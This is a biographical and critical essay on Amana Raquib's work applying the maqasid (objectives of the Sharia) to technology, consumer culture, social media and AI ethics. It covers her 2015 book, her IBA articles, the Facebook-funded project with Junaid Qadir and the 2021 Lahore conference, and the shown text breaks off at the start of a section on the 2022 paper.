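# Amana Raquib: her career and her writing on the Islamic ethics of technology and AI

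## Education in Karachi and Queensland, and the 2015 book on technology

Amana Raquib is an assistant professor at the Institute of Business Administration (IBA) in Karachi, Pakistan, who writes on the ethics of technology from an Islamic standpoint. Her main idea is that early Muslim theologians left a workable theory of human good that people today can use to judge machines. She set this out in her book, *Islamic Ethics of Technology*, and later applied it to artificial intelligence with the engineer Junaid Qadir and others. Her work is worth reading largely because, by her own account, Muslim scholars had written a good deal about science but very little about technology when she began.

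The *Faculty Profile* of the Institute of Business Administration (IBA), Karachi lists Raquib's degrees as a BA (Hons) in 2003 and an MA in 2004, both in philosophy at the University of Karachi, and a PhD in religion, philosophy and ethics at the University of Queensland in Australia in 2014. She worked at the University of Karachi as a "cooperative teacher" from July 2005 to February 2009, and lectured on ethics to its commerce undergraduates in 2006. After her doctorate, she was an adjunct assistant professor at Hamdard University from September 2014 to January 2015. She joined IBA in August 2015.

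In a 2022 interview for a podcast on what religious and secular traditions can offer technology ethics, Raquib explained how she came to the subject (the transcript is in the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*). While studying philosophy, she was also enrolled in a programme of close reading in Islamic scripture, and she would take questions from her philosophy classes and try to find their place in Islamic theology. Philosophy of science and political theory raised problems that she thought Muslims needed to deal with, and it surprised her how few Muslim intellectuals seemed aware of them. She attributed this to the colonial past, which she thought had left educated Muslims attached to science and technology without much sense of the underlying ethical questions. Western academics had already produced plenty of criticism, and as well as criticising,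 she wanted to build something out of Islamic ideas about reality, knowledge and conduct.

She began her doctorate intending to work on science, but it "somehow" turned into technology, and she gave the interviewer no reason for the change. The nearest thing to an explanation is in *The Islamic Standard for the Assessment of Modern Technology*, an eight-page article published in the journal *Revelation and Science* (2013). She wrote it at Queensland's School of History, Philosophy, Religion and Classics. In it she argues that Muslim scholars had framed a debate about the "Islamisation of science" but had hardly discussed technology in relation to Islamic values. She also challenges the belief that technology is a neutral instrument, good or bad only according to its use, which she says academics had given up but the public had not. Much of the article consists of questions, such as whether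 technology can serve compassion and community as well as practical convenience, and whether Muslims could rework it to encourage moderation and good character.

The gap was perhaps a little smaller than she suggested. In the same year, Saifuddeen, Wei and colleagues (2013), scholars in Malaysia, published an article that used the purposes of Islamic law as a checklist for science and technology. Raquib did not invent the approach, but she extended it to a book and brought to it a philosopher's interest in what technology is.

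The records at IBA do not show how the book relates to the Queensland thesis. The faculty profile lists the degree without a thesis title or supervisors, and the institute's repository entry for the book does not mention a thesis. Raquib says she began working on technology in 2010 or 2011. The article came out in 2013, the degree followed in 2014, and the book was published in 2015. The book could plausibly have grown out of the thesis, but this is a guess based on the subject and the dates.

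*Islamic Ethics of Technology* appears to have been published in 2015. The profile dates it to 10 April 2015, and the repository entry, Raquib (2015), *Islamic ethics of technology*, gives the same year. One bookseller's listing, which names Islamic Book Trust of Kuala Lumpur as the publisher, gives 2013. However, a library record for *Islamic ethics of technology* (2015) has the same ISBN as that listing and almost the same number of pages, so the two evidently describe a single edition. The repository also lists the book as work she did at IBA, although her appointment there began four months after publication. A paperback reissue, Raquib (2020), was independently published on 26 October 2020.

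### The objectives of the Sharia

The Sharia is the moral and legal guidance that Muslims derive from the Quran and the example of the Prophet Muhammad. Much of it consists of specific commands and prohibitions. Early theologians reasoned back from these to a small number of purposes, which they called the *maqasid*, or objectives. For example, if the purpose of the ban on wine is to protect the intellect, a jurist can use that purpose to judge a drug that scripture never mentions. This approach appeals to writers on technology because they too deal with things scripture doesn't mention, such as smartphones.

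The classical list has five objectives: the protection of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Some lists add honour or substitute it for another item, and Raquib acknowledges in the interview that scholars have disagreed over the details. She holds that the five are for all humanity, not only Muslims. Whatever protects them is *maslaha*, human good, and whatever damages them is *mafsada*, harm. A product can therefore sell very well and please its buyers but still count as harmful, which distinguishes this approach from any ethics that measures good by what people want.

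The theory also sorts goods into three ranks by urgency. Essentials are goods an objective cannot survive without, as life cannot survive without food. Needs are goods whose absence causes hardship but not ruin, and enhancements make life more comfortable or refined. A higher rank overrides a lower one, even when the two goods belong to different objectives. In Raquib's example, a more efficient way of caring for the sick saves money and so serves the objective of property, but probably only as an enhancement. She places compassion among the essentials of human life, because people who lose it lose something fundamental about being human. Compassion therefore takes priority over efficiency if the two conflict.

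The outcome depends almost entirely on how goods are sorted into the three ranks. A hospital manager could answer that an efficient ward frees beds and that free beds save lives, which would make efficiency an essential of life too, and the ranking would no longer decide the matter. Raquib acknowledges this difficulty, describing the application of the framework to new cases as "an ongoing debate". The ranks still give the argument an order. Anyone defending an efficient machine at the expense of compassion must show which objective the efficiency serves and how badly people need it, not just that it saves time.

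Another rule is that the community's good comes first when it conflicts with an individual's. Raquib calls this a maxim of ethics as well as of law, and says that scholars agree on it. In her account the two kinds of good usually support each other, since a person's moral and intellectual growth is tied to society's. But technology often brings them into conflict, because a device may suit each of its users and still gradually damage something they share.

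In the interview, she does not explain how this rule combines with the ranks. Suppose a surveillance system makes a whole city slightly more convenient but causes a few residents to lose their livelihoods through false accusations. The benefit is collective but only an enhancement, while the loss is individual but affects an essential. The priority of the collective, taken by itself, would justify the system, but the ranking would not. Going by rank seems closer to the spirit of her remarks on compassion and efficiency, though she does not discuss such a case.

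### The argument of the book

The book has three long chapters. The first, about 120 pages, presents the maqasid as an ethical theory. The second, about a hundred pages, covers the philosophical and cultural background of modern technology. The third, a little over ninety pages, combines the two into what Raquib calls an "objectives-oriented" ethics. The length of the first chapter suggests that she thought the ethical theory was the difficult part. Most discussion of the Sharia concerns rulings on whether a given act is permitted. Raquib wanted to widen it into a general theory of ends that could apply to a whole technological culture, and she had to defend that change before she could use it. The book's description presents this as *ijtihad*, a qualified scholar's effort to reason from the sources to a question they do not directly answer.

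The middle chapter describes the problem, which Raquib calls "postmodern technology", a term she explained on the podcast. In her account, modern technology came with optimism. People such as the American philosopher John Dewey believed in human betterment and saw technical progress as part of it. The destruction of the twentieth century damaged that belief in practice, philosophers undermined it in theory, and nothing replaced it. Without a shared account of what a human being is, people could no longer agree on what sort of individuals or societies they wanted. They therefore had no settled aim to design towards, and technology became an end in itself. The Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Tech on Earth Features Dr. Amana Raquib on 'Islam and Postmodern Technology'*, a summary that accompanied the episode, defines the term similarly, as innovation for its own sake with no moral tradition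 to guide it.

Her example was the video call she was on at the time, between Karachi and the United States. Its purpose was to discuss a serious ethical problem, which the participants could have done about as well by telephone or in person. But if they came to care more about having ever more sophisticated ways to stay in touch around the clock than about anything they might say to each other, the means would have replaced the end. The example is modest but good, because this can happen even when the equipment works better than ever.

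Raquib argues that when people have no final values to aim at, efficiency becomes their highest value by default, with convenience close behind. People can then justify a new product just by saying that it saves time or labour, and nobody asks what the time is for. This account of how people justify technology is easy to recognise, but there is more room to doubt her explanation that the trouble comes from moral outlooks that lack a deeper metaphysical basis.

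Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, spoke in the same Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab series. Like Raquib, she rejects the idea that technology is neutral and wants it to support human flourishing. But she thinks a single ethical framework for everyone is neither realistic nor desirable. She works from virtue ethics, which starts with the character people should develop and then turns to rules and outcomes, and she finds courage, honesty and compassion recurring in Aristotle, in Confucian thought and elsewhere. Vallor was not replying to Raquib, but if Vallor is right, people can agree on a fair number of ends without first agreeing on metaphysics, and the vacuum Raquib describes would have other causes, such as commercial pressure. Raquib herself notes that Christianity and nearly all other religions share the Islamic view of caring for the sick. This is some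 evidence of overlap, but only among religious traditions, where Raquib would expect it. Her claim that the five objectives are universal meets a similar difficulty, because a secular reader will readily accept life, intellect and property but probably not religion.

Raquib says that in the book she rejects strong technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. In her view, people and technology shape each other. Technology changes people, often irreversibly, but it does so because they allow it, and above all because of what they decide when they design it. She gives the example of Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, who imagined a smartphone in every hand and then brought it about. She says this vision steered the technology but was not itself technological, because it came from a wider culture with ideas about how human beings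 should live.

A second example, which Raquib borrows from the philosopher Hans Jonas, is harder to reconcile with this. People built steam engines to help mine coal, and the engines burned coal, so people had to mine more of it. She uses the example to show that no one can repair a technology in isolation, because each is connected to others, and she doubts that helping a company with just one product would work. The example also shows how each step makes the next hard to refuse. Her position is compatible with this if the freedom she has in mind belongs to societies over long periods, but it is much less plausible for an engineer with a deadline.

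In the last chapter, Raquib uses the objectives to fill the gap described in the middle one. She makes her own proposals about how they relate to one another and what each would require of technology. The five headings are traditional, but no body of scholars has agreed on what belongs under them in an age of networks and devices. Raquib had already extended the tradition in the 2013 article, which names the nurture of the self, compassion and community among the ultimate objectives of Islam. A jurist could accept all five classical objectives and still object that compassion is a virtue rather than an objective, or that community doesn't belong under any particular heading.

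Raquib uses two further ideas to connect the additions. One is *fitrah*, the human nature that, in Islamic belief, God gives to every person. She treats it as the standard for well-being, which she thinks is very difficult to define otherwise. In her view, sociability is part of fitrah, so loneliness is a real harm even when people have chosen the habits that produce it, and a video chat with a sick relative does not fully replace a visit. The other is *tazkiya*, the purification of the self through moral and spiritual discipline, a term that appears in the titles of her later work. Visiting the sick also benefits the visitor, because it shows how frail life is and gives the visitor a chance to do good and become better by doing it. A device that took over the whole task might serve the patient adequately but would remove that chance, a loss that would not show up in an assessment based only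 on the patient's recovery.

Raquib addresses designers more than users because she thinks the decisive choices are made in design. She recalls that when she started, most of the discussion was about responsible use and little of it was about the people who made the technology. Her next publication on the subject was the chapter "Maqasid al Shariah" in *Islamic Perspectives on Science and Technology*, a 2016 volume that M. H. Kamali edited with others. The chapter's subtitle describes the objectives as a traditional guide to designing technology that benefits humanity. In the interview she sets four conditions for a technology: the right intention, the right objective, the right design and the right consequences. Good results alone are not enough, because Islamic ethics, as she presents it, considers consequences but is not purely consequentialist. She says engineers tend to see themselves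 as problem solvers and concentrate on productivity and removing errors. She wants them to ask first whether anyone needs the technology.

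## Teaching and research at IBA Karachi since 2015

At the Institute of Business Administration (IBA), Karachi, Raquib has written less about the engineers who design products and more about the people who sell and buy them. IBA is a natural place for this work. According to Dawn's *IBA appoints new chair* (2016), it was one of Pakistan's leading business schools and was making a strong push into the social sciences. Its department of Social Sciences and Liberal Arts was new and had just got its second head, so Raquib arrived while IBA was still building it. She is still an assistant professor, the rank at which she joined, and IBA now lists her department as Social Sciences.

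Her profile lists six courses. "Philosophy, Logic and Ethics", "Islamic Scholarly Tradition" and "Socioeconomic Philosophy of Islam" sound like broad introductions, while "Are We Becoming Post-Human: Technology, Society, Ethics" and "Ghazalian Self and Good Life" are closer to her own writing. The sixth, "Culminating Experience II", is named after the final project that IBA's social science undergraduates complete. The profile has no course outlines or reading lists. IBA Karachi's *Research*, an undated page on the department's work, describes her aim as teaching critical thinking and moral reasoning that students can apply to their own lives. In 2021 she and a co-author, Muhammad Asif Jaffer, presented a teaching case on religion and professional choices at a business ethics conference.

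Between 2019 and 2021 she co-wrote four conceptual articles on consumption, the self and social media. She and her co-authors argued from scripture, Muslim theologians and other people's research, and collected no data of their own.

### Consumer culture and the halal industry

Raquib wrote the first article, *Entrepreneurship as an Agent for Social-Ethical Reform* (2019), with Imran Khan, another assistant professor at IBA. They begin by complaining that Islamic business ethics has become too narrow. Muslim business owners learn to avoid interest, fraud and forbidden goods, to treat employees and customers fairly, and perhaps to give money to a school or hospital. A company can do all this and still make its money by persuading people that they need things they don't, usually by linking the product to their identity or status.

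They mainly criticise the halal industry, which sells food, fashion, cosmetics and home finance as religiously permissible. They use the term "halalised consumption" for a way of life that is wasteful even though each purchase may be lawful. They explain this through *shahwah*, the appetite that Islamic ethics regards as innate and necessary for survival. Appetite is healthy only in moderation. Even when products are labelled halal, advertising stimulates appetite until people can no longer tell acquired wants from real needs, and buyers are then rewarded with both the product and other people's approval.

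Raquib and Khan want businesses to ask which of the objectives a product serves, at which rank, and which it damages. In their first example, they argue that if organic food is healthier, a Muslim community should not have separate markets for organic and other food, because trade in unhealthy food should count as at least reprehensible. They do not examine the empirical question of whether ordinary produce is hazardous. Cheap food also protects life, and a poor family might eat less if only the organic market remained.

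Raquib and Khan treat clothing, a harder case, more carefully. Cheap new clothes use up resources and damage health, which harms the objectives of life, lineage and property. But if Muslims switched to second-hand clothes, textile factories might close, which would also harm property. Raquib and Khan suggest that the factories could work with recycled material. They concede that demand for recycled cloth would also fall if people bought only what they needed, and they expect work to move into cleaning, repairing and tailoring. They do not estimate how many textile workers those trades could employ. Because either choice could harm property, the list of objectives cannot settle the matter without a forecast of this kind.

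Raquib and Khan also raise the puzzle of why Western companies such as H&M have led the way in recycling clothes when researchers on Islamic entrepreneurship describe Muslim societies as less materialistic than Western ones. In a note, they say they see no Muslim entrepreneur taking such initiatives, but they base this sweeping claim on a handful of press articles and company websites. They do mention Khazanay, a Pakistani online shop for used trainers and shirts, but observe that its website gives no ethical reason for selling them. Reselling a shirt saves the same amount of cloth whatever the seller's motive, but Raquib counts right intention among the conditions of a good technology and seems to hold shops to the same standard.

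The article also has the clearest statement of an idea that recurs in her work at IBA, that character has to change before technology can help. Raquib and Khan would rather have entrepreneurs build business models around *tazkiya*, the purification of the self, than spend money inventing new recyclable fabrics. They compare the usual environmental advice to nutrition advice that tells people which supermarket aisles to avoid but not how to resist temptation.

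### The self that consumes

This argument needs an account of how people acquire self-restraint, which Raquib, Javaid and Anjum tried to give in *Creation of the Islamic Self for Sustainability* (2020). Omar Javaid was at the Institute of Business Management, also in Karachi, and Gulnaz Anjum was in Raquib's department. The three argue that young people base their self-worth on what they own and display. If so, buying less would lower their self-worth, and few will agree to do it. They propose basing self-worth instead on virtues such as contentment, gratitude and frugality, which don't depend on buying anything.

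Much of the psychology comes from al-Ghazali, the Persian theologian who died in 1111. In his account, as Raquib and colleagues present it, a person has an outward physical form and an inward spiritual self. The body is drawn to immediate gratification and the ego to pride and envy, while the spirit is the source of humility and patience. Al-Ghazali uses "heart" for the faculty that tells right from wrong and connects a person to God, and the intellect works closely with it. Raquib and colleagues combine this with the work of Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century theologian who stressed *sabr*, the self-control that lets people act on what they know to be right. Through training, called *tazkiya*, the self moves from a state inclined to evil, to one of self-reproach, and then to one of peace. On this view, overconsumption is a failure of self-control, and learning more about the climate will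 not correct it.

On this reading, neither theologian asks people to give up pleasure. Ibn al-Qayyim held that a pleasure is worthy if it contributes to human flourishing, and he compared pleasures that do not to a poisoned meal that tastes good at first. Raquib and her colleagues apply the comparison to a century of mass consumption.

They also call tazkiya, the purification of the self, the ultimate objective of the Sharia. This is a stronger claim than Raquib made in her 2013 article, which named the nurture of the self as one of several ultimate objectives. The stronger claim would help in cases like the clothing one, because it gives a reason to prefer restraint when the other objectives conflict. But it also makes the framework harder for a government to use. Officials can measure whether water is clean or factories are closing, but they have no obvious way to measure tazkiya, and many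 people would not want them to try.

In a sequel, *Creation of the Islamic Self for Sustainability*, Javaid, Raquib and Nasir (2021) trace weak self-worth to childhood. Parents under constant stress tend to ignore a child's anger or grief, or to quiet it with chocolate, a toy or YouTube. The child concludes that something is wrong with him or her, and as an adult may shop to dull the pain. Schools make this worse by ranking pupils on a curve, which labels most of them mediocre. Javaid and colleagues contrast this with the Prophet, who in their account criticised behaviour rather than the person, adapted his teaching to each listener and did not grade his companions.

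Marium Nasir, the third author, was at Javaid's institute. The three based the article on a review of existing research, for which they could select works that explain how parenting and teaching affect self-image. This method is reasonable for building a hypothesis but poor for testing one, since authors who choose works for their explanations may miss the evidence against them. The three acknowledge that the framework needs further support from practice in families, schools and markets. There are many steps between being neglected as a child and owning too many clothes, and income, fashion and falling prices could each account for part of the outcome.

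In the last, more practical part of the article, Javaid and colleagues recommend local production, rainwater storage in Karachi, and buildings that need less air conditioning. Their best example is bread. Bakers on almost every street in the subcontinent make naan, and customers can take it home hot in a cloth bag. A few large brands make the sliced bread that people eat at breakfast, and it needs plastic packaging for the journey across the city. If local bakeries made both, the plastic would be unnecessary. This is a good proposal, but it somewhat undercuts the claim that character must change first, because people with a baker nearby can use a cloth bag whether or not they have curbed their appetites.

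### Social media and boredom

Raquib and Talat Zubair, a graduate student at IBA, apply the same ideas to social media, which is designed to make restraint difficult, in *Islamic Perspective on Social Media Technology, Addiction, and Human Values* (Zubair and Raquib, 2020). They explain that social media companies earn more from advertisers the longer users stay, and describe the features that keep them there. Pulling down the screen to refresh a feed works like a slot machine, because the reward is unpredictable. Snapchat counts the consecutive days on which two people have exchanged pictures, and they lose the count if they miss a day. "Stories" disappear after 24 hours, and feeds have no end where a person might naturally stop.

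Apps that limit screen time may reduce overuse, but Zubair and Raquib doubt that they can restore the values that social media has altered. They distinguish a tool, which someone can put down, from a technology, which includes the habits, businesses and expectations that surround it. So a woman who deletes her accounts still has dinner with friends who are looking at their phones. They think the values that have suffered are health, close relationships, solitude and attention to the present moment, and they cite the Quran or reports of the Prophet's sayings in support of each.

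Zubair and Raquib then apply the three ranks of human good. They class access to information and freedom of expression as enhancements, because both improve the intellect, and awareness of God as an essential, because they believe the intellect cannot be preserved without it. They conclude that designers should never pursue information and expression at the expense of religious awareness. A secular reader will reject this ranking, and a Muslim might also question it, since people who cannot find out what is happening cannot reason well about it. It is also unclear that information and expression conflict with religious awareness. Most of the harm that Zubair and Raquib describe comes from particular features, such as the endless feed, which a company could remove without restricting what anyone says.

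Zubair and Raquib explain the cause less convincingly than they describe the features. They say companies exploit users because social media has no definite purpose. Yet by their own account the companies do have a definite purpose, which is to hold people's attention and sell it. They cite Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who admitted that its creators knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. Zubair and Raquib could reply that profit is not a purpose worth having. That is a fair moral criticism, but profit would still be the likely cause, and changing how the companies make money might then help as much as a change in metaphysics.

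They also say that research from the previous five years confirmed the predictions in Raquib's 2015 book. The studies they cite support some of her worries. One found that social media use was associated with depression among young American adults, and another found that people who cut down on it felt less lonely and depressed. These findings are evidence of harm, but they do not show that the loss of a shared metaphysics caused it.

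The article also complicates the idea that character comes first, because if platforms weaken self-restraint, people may need better platforms before they can develop the character to want them. The 2021 article on parents and schools suggests one solution, which is to start with children before the habit takes hold, although Javaid and colleagues do not present it as an answer to this problem.

Zubair and Raquib say that idle time used to be an opportunity for contemplation, and that people now experience it as emptiness and reach for their phones. Some evidence for this claim comes from interviews that Qurarulain Farooqui used to study how young adults experience boredom in *Exploring the impact of technology on the experience of boredom in millennials* (2018), an undergraduate thesis that Raquib supervised. Farooqui concluded that technology had long suppressed boredom, but that boredom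 was coming back as a longing that none of the available options could satisfy. Interviews like these can show what endless scrolling feels like, but not whether it causes the longing or results from it. In June 2021 Raquib and Farooqui contributed a paper on technology, boredom and "intellectual-spiritual lethargy" to a congress in Malaysia. Given its subject, the paper probably drew on the thesis, but IBA lists only its title.

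### The project on spiritual struggle and consumption

The profile names Raquib as principal investigator of a funded project called "Spiritual Struggle, Ecofriendly Consumption, And Satisfaction with Life". IBA Karachi appears to describe the same project on the department's research page, where it says that she and Anjum are studying *tadabbur*, or reflection on the Quran, and its effects on spiritual struggle, hedonistic consumption, gratitude and environmental consciousness. This would directly test her main claim by examining whether a spiritual practice changes how people consume. Neither page gives a sample, a method or a date, and the publications on her profile include no results from the project.

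*A multiple mediation model testing whether the relationship between materialism and life satisfaction...* (Anjum, Wilt and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published study to such a test. Raquib is not an author, and the study does not report the project's results. Anjum and colleagues surveyed 404 Muslims in Pakistan aged 19 to 32. More materialistic participants were less satisfied with their lives and less grateful. They also scored lower on spiritual jihad, which here means treating a moral struggle as a way to grow closer to God. Lower spiritual jihad partly accounted for the link between materialism and dissatisfaction, but gratitude did not account for a significant part of it.

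This fits Raquib's emphasis on inner struggle better than it fits her hopes for gratitude. The support is weak, though, because a survey taken at one time cannot show whether spiritual effort reduces materialism or materialism reduces spiritual effort. In an earlier survey of Pakistani students, the more materialistic ones were more satisfied. Anjum and colleagues also asked about attitudes, not purchases, so they could not tell whether people who struggle against their appetites buy less.

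## Work with Junaid Qadir and the move to AI, 2019 to 2021

During the same years Raquib also worked with Junaid Qadir, a professor of electrical engineering at the Information Technology University (ITU) in Lahore, and in this work she moved from technology in general to artificial intelligence. The published record does not show how they met, but each had expertise useful to the other. Raquib had argued since her book that designers make the decisive moral choices, but she was trained in philosophy and religion. Qadir knew how the systems worked and had begun to write about their dangers. He co-wrote a 2016 article on what big data could do for human development and a 2019 article on the risks of using it that way. He also studied how attackers can fool the machine learning systems in hospitals and driverless cars.

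### Fake news and the duty to verify

Their first joint article was *Combating Fake News, Misinformation, and Machine Learning Generated Fakes*, in which Zubair, Raquib and Qadir (2019) discuss fake news articles, "filter bubbles" (feeds that mostly show people what they already agree with), social media bots that pose as human users, and deepfakes (videos fabricated with machine learning). They conclude that these technologies break the commandment to spread truth and counter falsehood. They offer guidelines for countering deception, based on the Quran, the Prophet's teachings and the practice of early Muslim scholars, and suggest how to develop such technologies in keeping with Islamic ethics.

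The Islamic tradition has many rules about checking a story before repeating it. One verse of the Quran (49:6) tells believers to verify a report from an unreliable person, in case they harm others out of ignorance. In a well-known saying, the Prophet warned that repeating everything one hears is enough to make a person a liar. The scholars who collected such sayings applied this caution methodically. They recorded who had heard each saying from whom, asked whether those people could have met, and looked into each one's honesty and memory. If one link in the chain was weak, they gave the saying less weight, however convincing it sounded.

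This method suits deepfakes well because it judges a report largely by its source. Viewers can no longer trust a video because it looks real, but they can still ask who filmed it and who passed it on. The number of sources makes this difficult. The scholars spent generations assessing a limited body of narrators, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may meet dozens of strangers in an hour, some of them bots. Users who tried to verify everything would end up sharing almost nothing. That may be good advice, but it would not stop anyone from producing fakes, so it matters that Zubair and colleagues also address the technology's developers.

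The verdict fits filter bubbles less well. A feed can mislead people by showing them only some of the true stories and leaving others out. To condemn it as untruthful, one has to read the duty to spread truth as a duty to give people a fair picture of the world, which is a much more demanding standard. Zubair and colleagues also say that the technologies themselves violate the commandment, not only the people who misuse them. This agrees with Raquib's view that technology is not neutral, but it is hard to defend for the technique behind deepfakes, since a film studio can use it to dub an actor's lines with the actor's consent.

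### Excellence when nobody is checking

The next joint publication, *Spiritual Excellence (Ihsan) for Professionals* (Raquib, Qadir and Ahmed, 2020), is a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of Islamic economics and finance. It is mainly for people who work in Islamic finance and has little to do with machines. *Ihsan* means excellence, or doing a thing beautifully. In a famous saying, the Prophet defined it as worshipping God as though you see him, because even if you do not see him, he sees you. Raquib and colleagues draw mostly on reports of the Prophet's words and deeds, describe seven ways to become a person of ihsan, and discuss what the idea could add to modern professional ethics.

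The chapter extends Raquib's argument about character from consumers to professionals. A banker or an engineer makes many decisions that no client or regulator will ever check. Believing that God is watching gives them a reason to make those decisions carefully, which a written code cannot easily do. But this reason motivates only believers, and even a scrupulous engineer may not foresee what a complicated product will do once millions of people use it.

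Raquib and Qadir returned to economics in April 2021, when they presented "As Sacred, As Sustainable", a paper on the moral side of sustainability. The Institute of Business Administration, Karachi lists it among Raquib's conference papers. By then, AI had become their main joint project.

### The Facebook award

In December 2019 Facebook, working with a research centre at the University of Hong Kong and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, launched a scheme to fund research on AI ethics in the Asia Pacific. Facebook wanted independent work that took account of "local traditional knowledge" and regional differences. Meta Research's *Facebook announces award recipients of the Ethics in AI Research Initiative* (2020) lists eight winning projects, including Qadir and Raquib's "Culturally informed pro-social AI regulation and persuasion framework". Qadir was the principal investigator and Raquib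 the co-investigator. Other winners planned to study AI in emergency medicine, elderly care and decisions that affect people's dignity. None of the eight project titles mentions religion.

In a joint interview with Daily Pakistan soon afterwards, *Incorporating the Muslim narrative in AI Research*, the two said that the Muslim voice was conspicuously missing from discussions of AI ethics, and that they wanted to search the history of Islamic jurisprudence for precedents on regulating technology. They had been working in the area for "the past couple of years", and the award would pay for six more months. They said that bringing the work to maturity would take longer and need a bigger team, and that they hoped mainly to lay the groundwork.

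Qadir said that the project needed people from more than one discipline because it covered science, engineering, philosophy and religion, and that Raquib would bring the perspective of the humanities and her experience of writing the book. She described her contribution as a philosophical appraisal of the status quo and an ethical foundation "grounded in a faith-based paradigm". She said the research was primarily for developers, engineers and policymakers.

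Qadir gave the clearest description of what the framework would require. AI should bring *maslaha* (human good), and people should mitigate any *mafsada* (harm) that comes with it. This meant that AI should be secure, transparent and accountable, include everyone, treat people with fairness and dignity, and allow them to thrive physically, mentally and spiritually. A secular company could agree to nearly all of this and would hesitate only at the word "spiritually". Unlike Raquib's account of the objectives, his list has no ranking, so a designer cannot use it to decide what to give up when two goods conflict.

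They also gave different reasons for using Islamic ethics. Qadir made the practical argument that people are more likely to accept a code rooted in their own culture than one that seems alien, and that more than two billion people follow the Islamic tradition. Raquib wanted to explain the framework in terms a global audience could understand, and hoped it would offer a "moral and teleological compass", meaning a guide to what technology is for. Qadir's reason would equally support a Confucian code in China or a Catholic one in Poland, and it does not show that any of these codes is right. Raquib's reason is more ambitious because it requires people outside the tradition to be convinced by the Islamic account of human purposes.

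The choice of readers also weakens the practical argument. Muslims may well accept an Islamic code more readily, but many of the systems they use come from companies in the United States and China, so many of the people who would have to follow the code would not find it familiar. Governments in Muslim countries could address this by setting conditions for foreign companies. Qadir pointed out that the Islamic tradition offers both legal instruments for the state and incentives for individuals, which may be why the project's title pairs "regulation" with "persuasion".

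Qadir and Raquib named two difficulties when asked. The framework had to be true to Islamic principles while engaging with modern work on the ethics of technology, and it had to reflect the diversity of Islamic scholarship. The second is probably harder, because Muslim scholars disagree about both the sources and how to reason from them. An engineer needs one answer, so whoever chooses it has to take a side in those disagreements.

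Their joint answers also describe harm a little differently from Raquib's earlier work. They said that AI "in the wrong hands" can hurt people, for example through surveillance. This is close to the view of technology as a neutral instrument, which she had rejected since 2013. They added that well-meant systems can cause harm by accident, as when a biased program makes unfair decisions about certain communities. Neither kind of harm quite covers her main worry, that a technology may work as intended and be used by decent people, yet still change what people value.

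### What a longer life is for

Raquib returned to that worry in a 2021 WIRED UK article, where she complained that technology had been imposed on Muslims, so that nobody asks why it is needed. This sharpens her earlier point about the colonial past. People in Karachi buy phones and apps willingly but had almost no influence over how they were designed, so "imposed" describes the design more accurately than the purchase.

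She also said that a longer life has no value in itself. This is compatible with her framework, which includes the protection of life among its five objectives, because protecting people from being killed, starved or left untreated is different from adding years without limit. A believer may still value the extra years for the worship, kindness and moral growth they make possible. Her remark is similar to her question about what people will do with the time that labour-saving devices free up.

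Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, a computer scientist who works on AI in health care, replied that both doctors and algorithms have to allocate scarce resources. If a hospital has ten ventilators and fifteen patients who need one, someone has to choose, and refusing to use an algorithm just leaves the choice to a doctor, who may be tired or prejudiced. Raquib's principle does not settle who should get a ventilator, because all fifteen patients want to survive and none is seeking to live for ever.

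Her question still applies at an earlier stage, because designers have to decide what counts as a benefit before an algorithm can rank patients. An obvious measure is the number of years a patient is likely to gain, which favours the young over the old and the healthy over the disabled. Someone who denies that extra years are valuable in themselves has a reason to object to that measure, and would then have to offer the hospital a better one. Ahmad is right that rationing cannot be avoided, but the system's designers still have to justify how the system rations care.

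### The Lahore conference

As part of the Facebook project, Raquib and Qadir helped to convene the First International Conference on Islamic Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Lahore in December 2021, eighteen months after the award. Islamic scholars, Muslim AI professionals, ethicists and specialists in policy and design took part in person or online. Raquib's paper was about using the *maqasid* to develop AI that benefits people, according to the Institute of Business Administration, Karachi.

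She and Qadir later published twelve points on which, they said, the participants had agreed after two days of discussion. Jasser Auda, who has written books on the objectives, was among those who advised on the list. The list includes only points of agreement, so it is hard to tell where the participants differed. Some points are so general that few people would dispute them, such as that AI could do great good and great harm, and that no one should use it to promote injustice.

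The participants counted spiritual as well as material harms, and they named six human interests that ethics, policy and law should protect, adding dignity to the classical five. They agreed that technology alone will not solve the problems it causes and that people's habits and outlook must also change, as Raquib had argued about consumption. They also held that principles are not enough without education, economic arrangements and laws to support them. This is a useful correction to her articles on consumer culture, which sometimes rely mainly on self-restraint.

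The most practical point is about new fields that promise both benefit and harm. The participants agreed that preventing harm has priority over gaining benefits, a long-established maxim of Islamic law. They added that certain or very likely harms and benefits take priority over supposed ones. The two rules work well together when the harm is likely and the benefit speculative. They conflict in a case such as a program that reliably detects cancer, but whose critics fear that radiologists who depend on it will gradually lose their skill. Under the first rule, the critics' concern takes priority because they want to prevent a harm. Under the second, the program's benefit takes priority because it is known and the harm is a guess. The list gives no way to choose between the two rules, and much of the argument about AI concerns cases like this one.

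The participants also criticised large technology companies, some of which have more users than large nations have people, for putting their own commercial interests first. They called for national and international institutions to make sure that technology benefits all of humanity. Facebook, which funded the project, is one such company. Raquib and Qadir acknowledged the money as an unrestricted gift and stated that Facebook had neither chosen nor influenced the conference's agenda.

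There is some reason to believe them. A sponsor that controlled the agenda would probably not have wanted that criticism on the list. Raquib also openly criticized Facebook in her article with Zubair on social media addiction, which came out five months after the award. But a company that leaves the agenda alone can still influence research by choosing which proposals to fund. A project on religious principles for developers in general, which Qadir said would not focus on any one company's technology, was a fairly comfortable choice for Facebook. A proposal to investigate how its own feed affected users in Pakistan would have been a harder test of what it was willing to fund.

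## The 2022 paper on AI ethics and its reception to 2026

In June 2022, six months after the Lahore conference, Raquib, Bilal Channa, Talat Zubair and Junaid Qadir published *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence*, the paper that contains the twelve points of agreement. According to its note on contributions, Raquib and Qadir conceived it together, and Raquib wrote the first draft with Channa and Zubair. Qadir then edited it heavily, added sections and figures, reorganised it and rewrote the conclusion, so it is risky to attribute any one sentence to Raquib. Most of the argument follows from her book, but the conclusion repeats a point Qadir had made to Daily Pakistan, that Muslims will more readily accept a code rooted in their own culture.

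### Why before how

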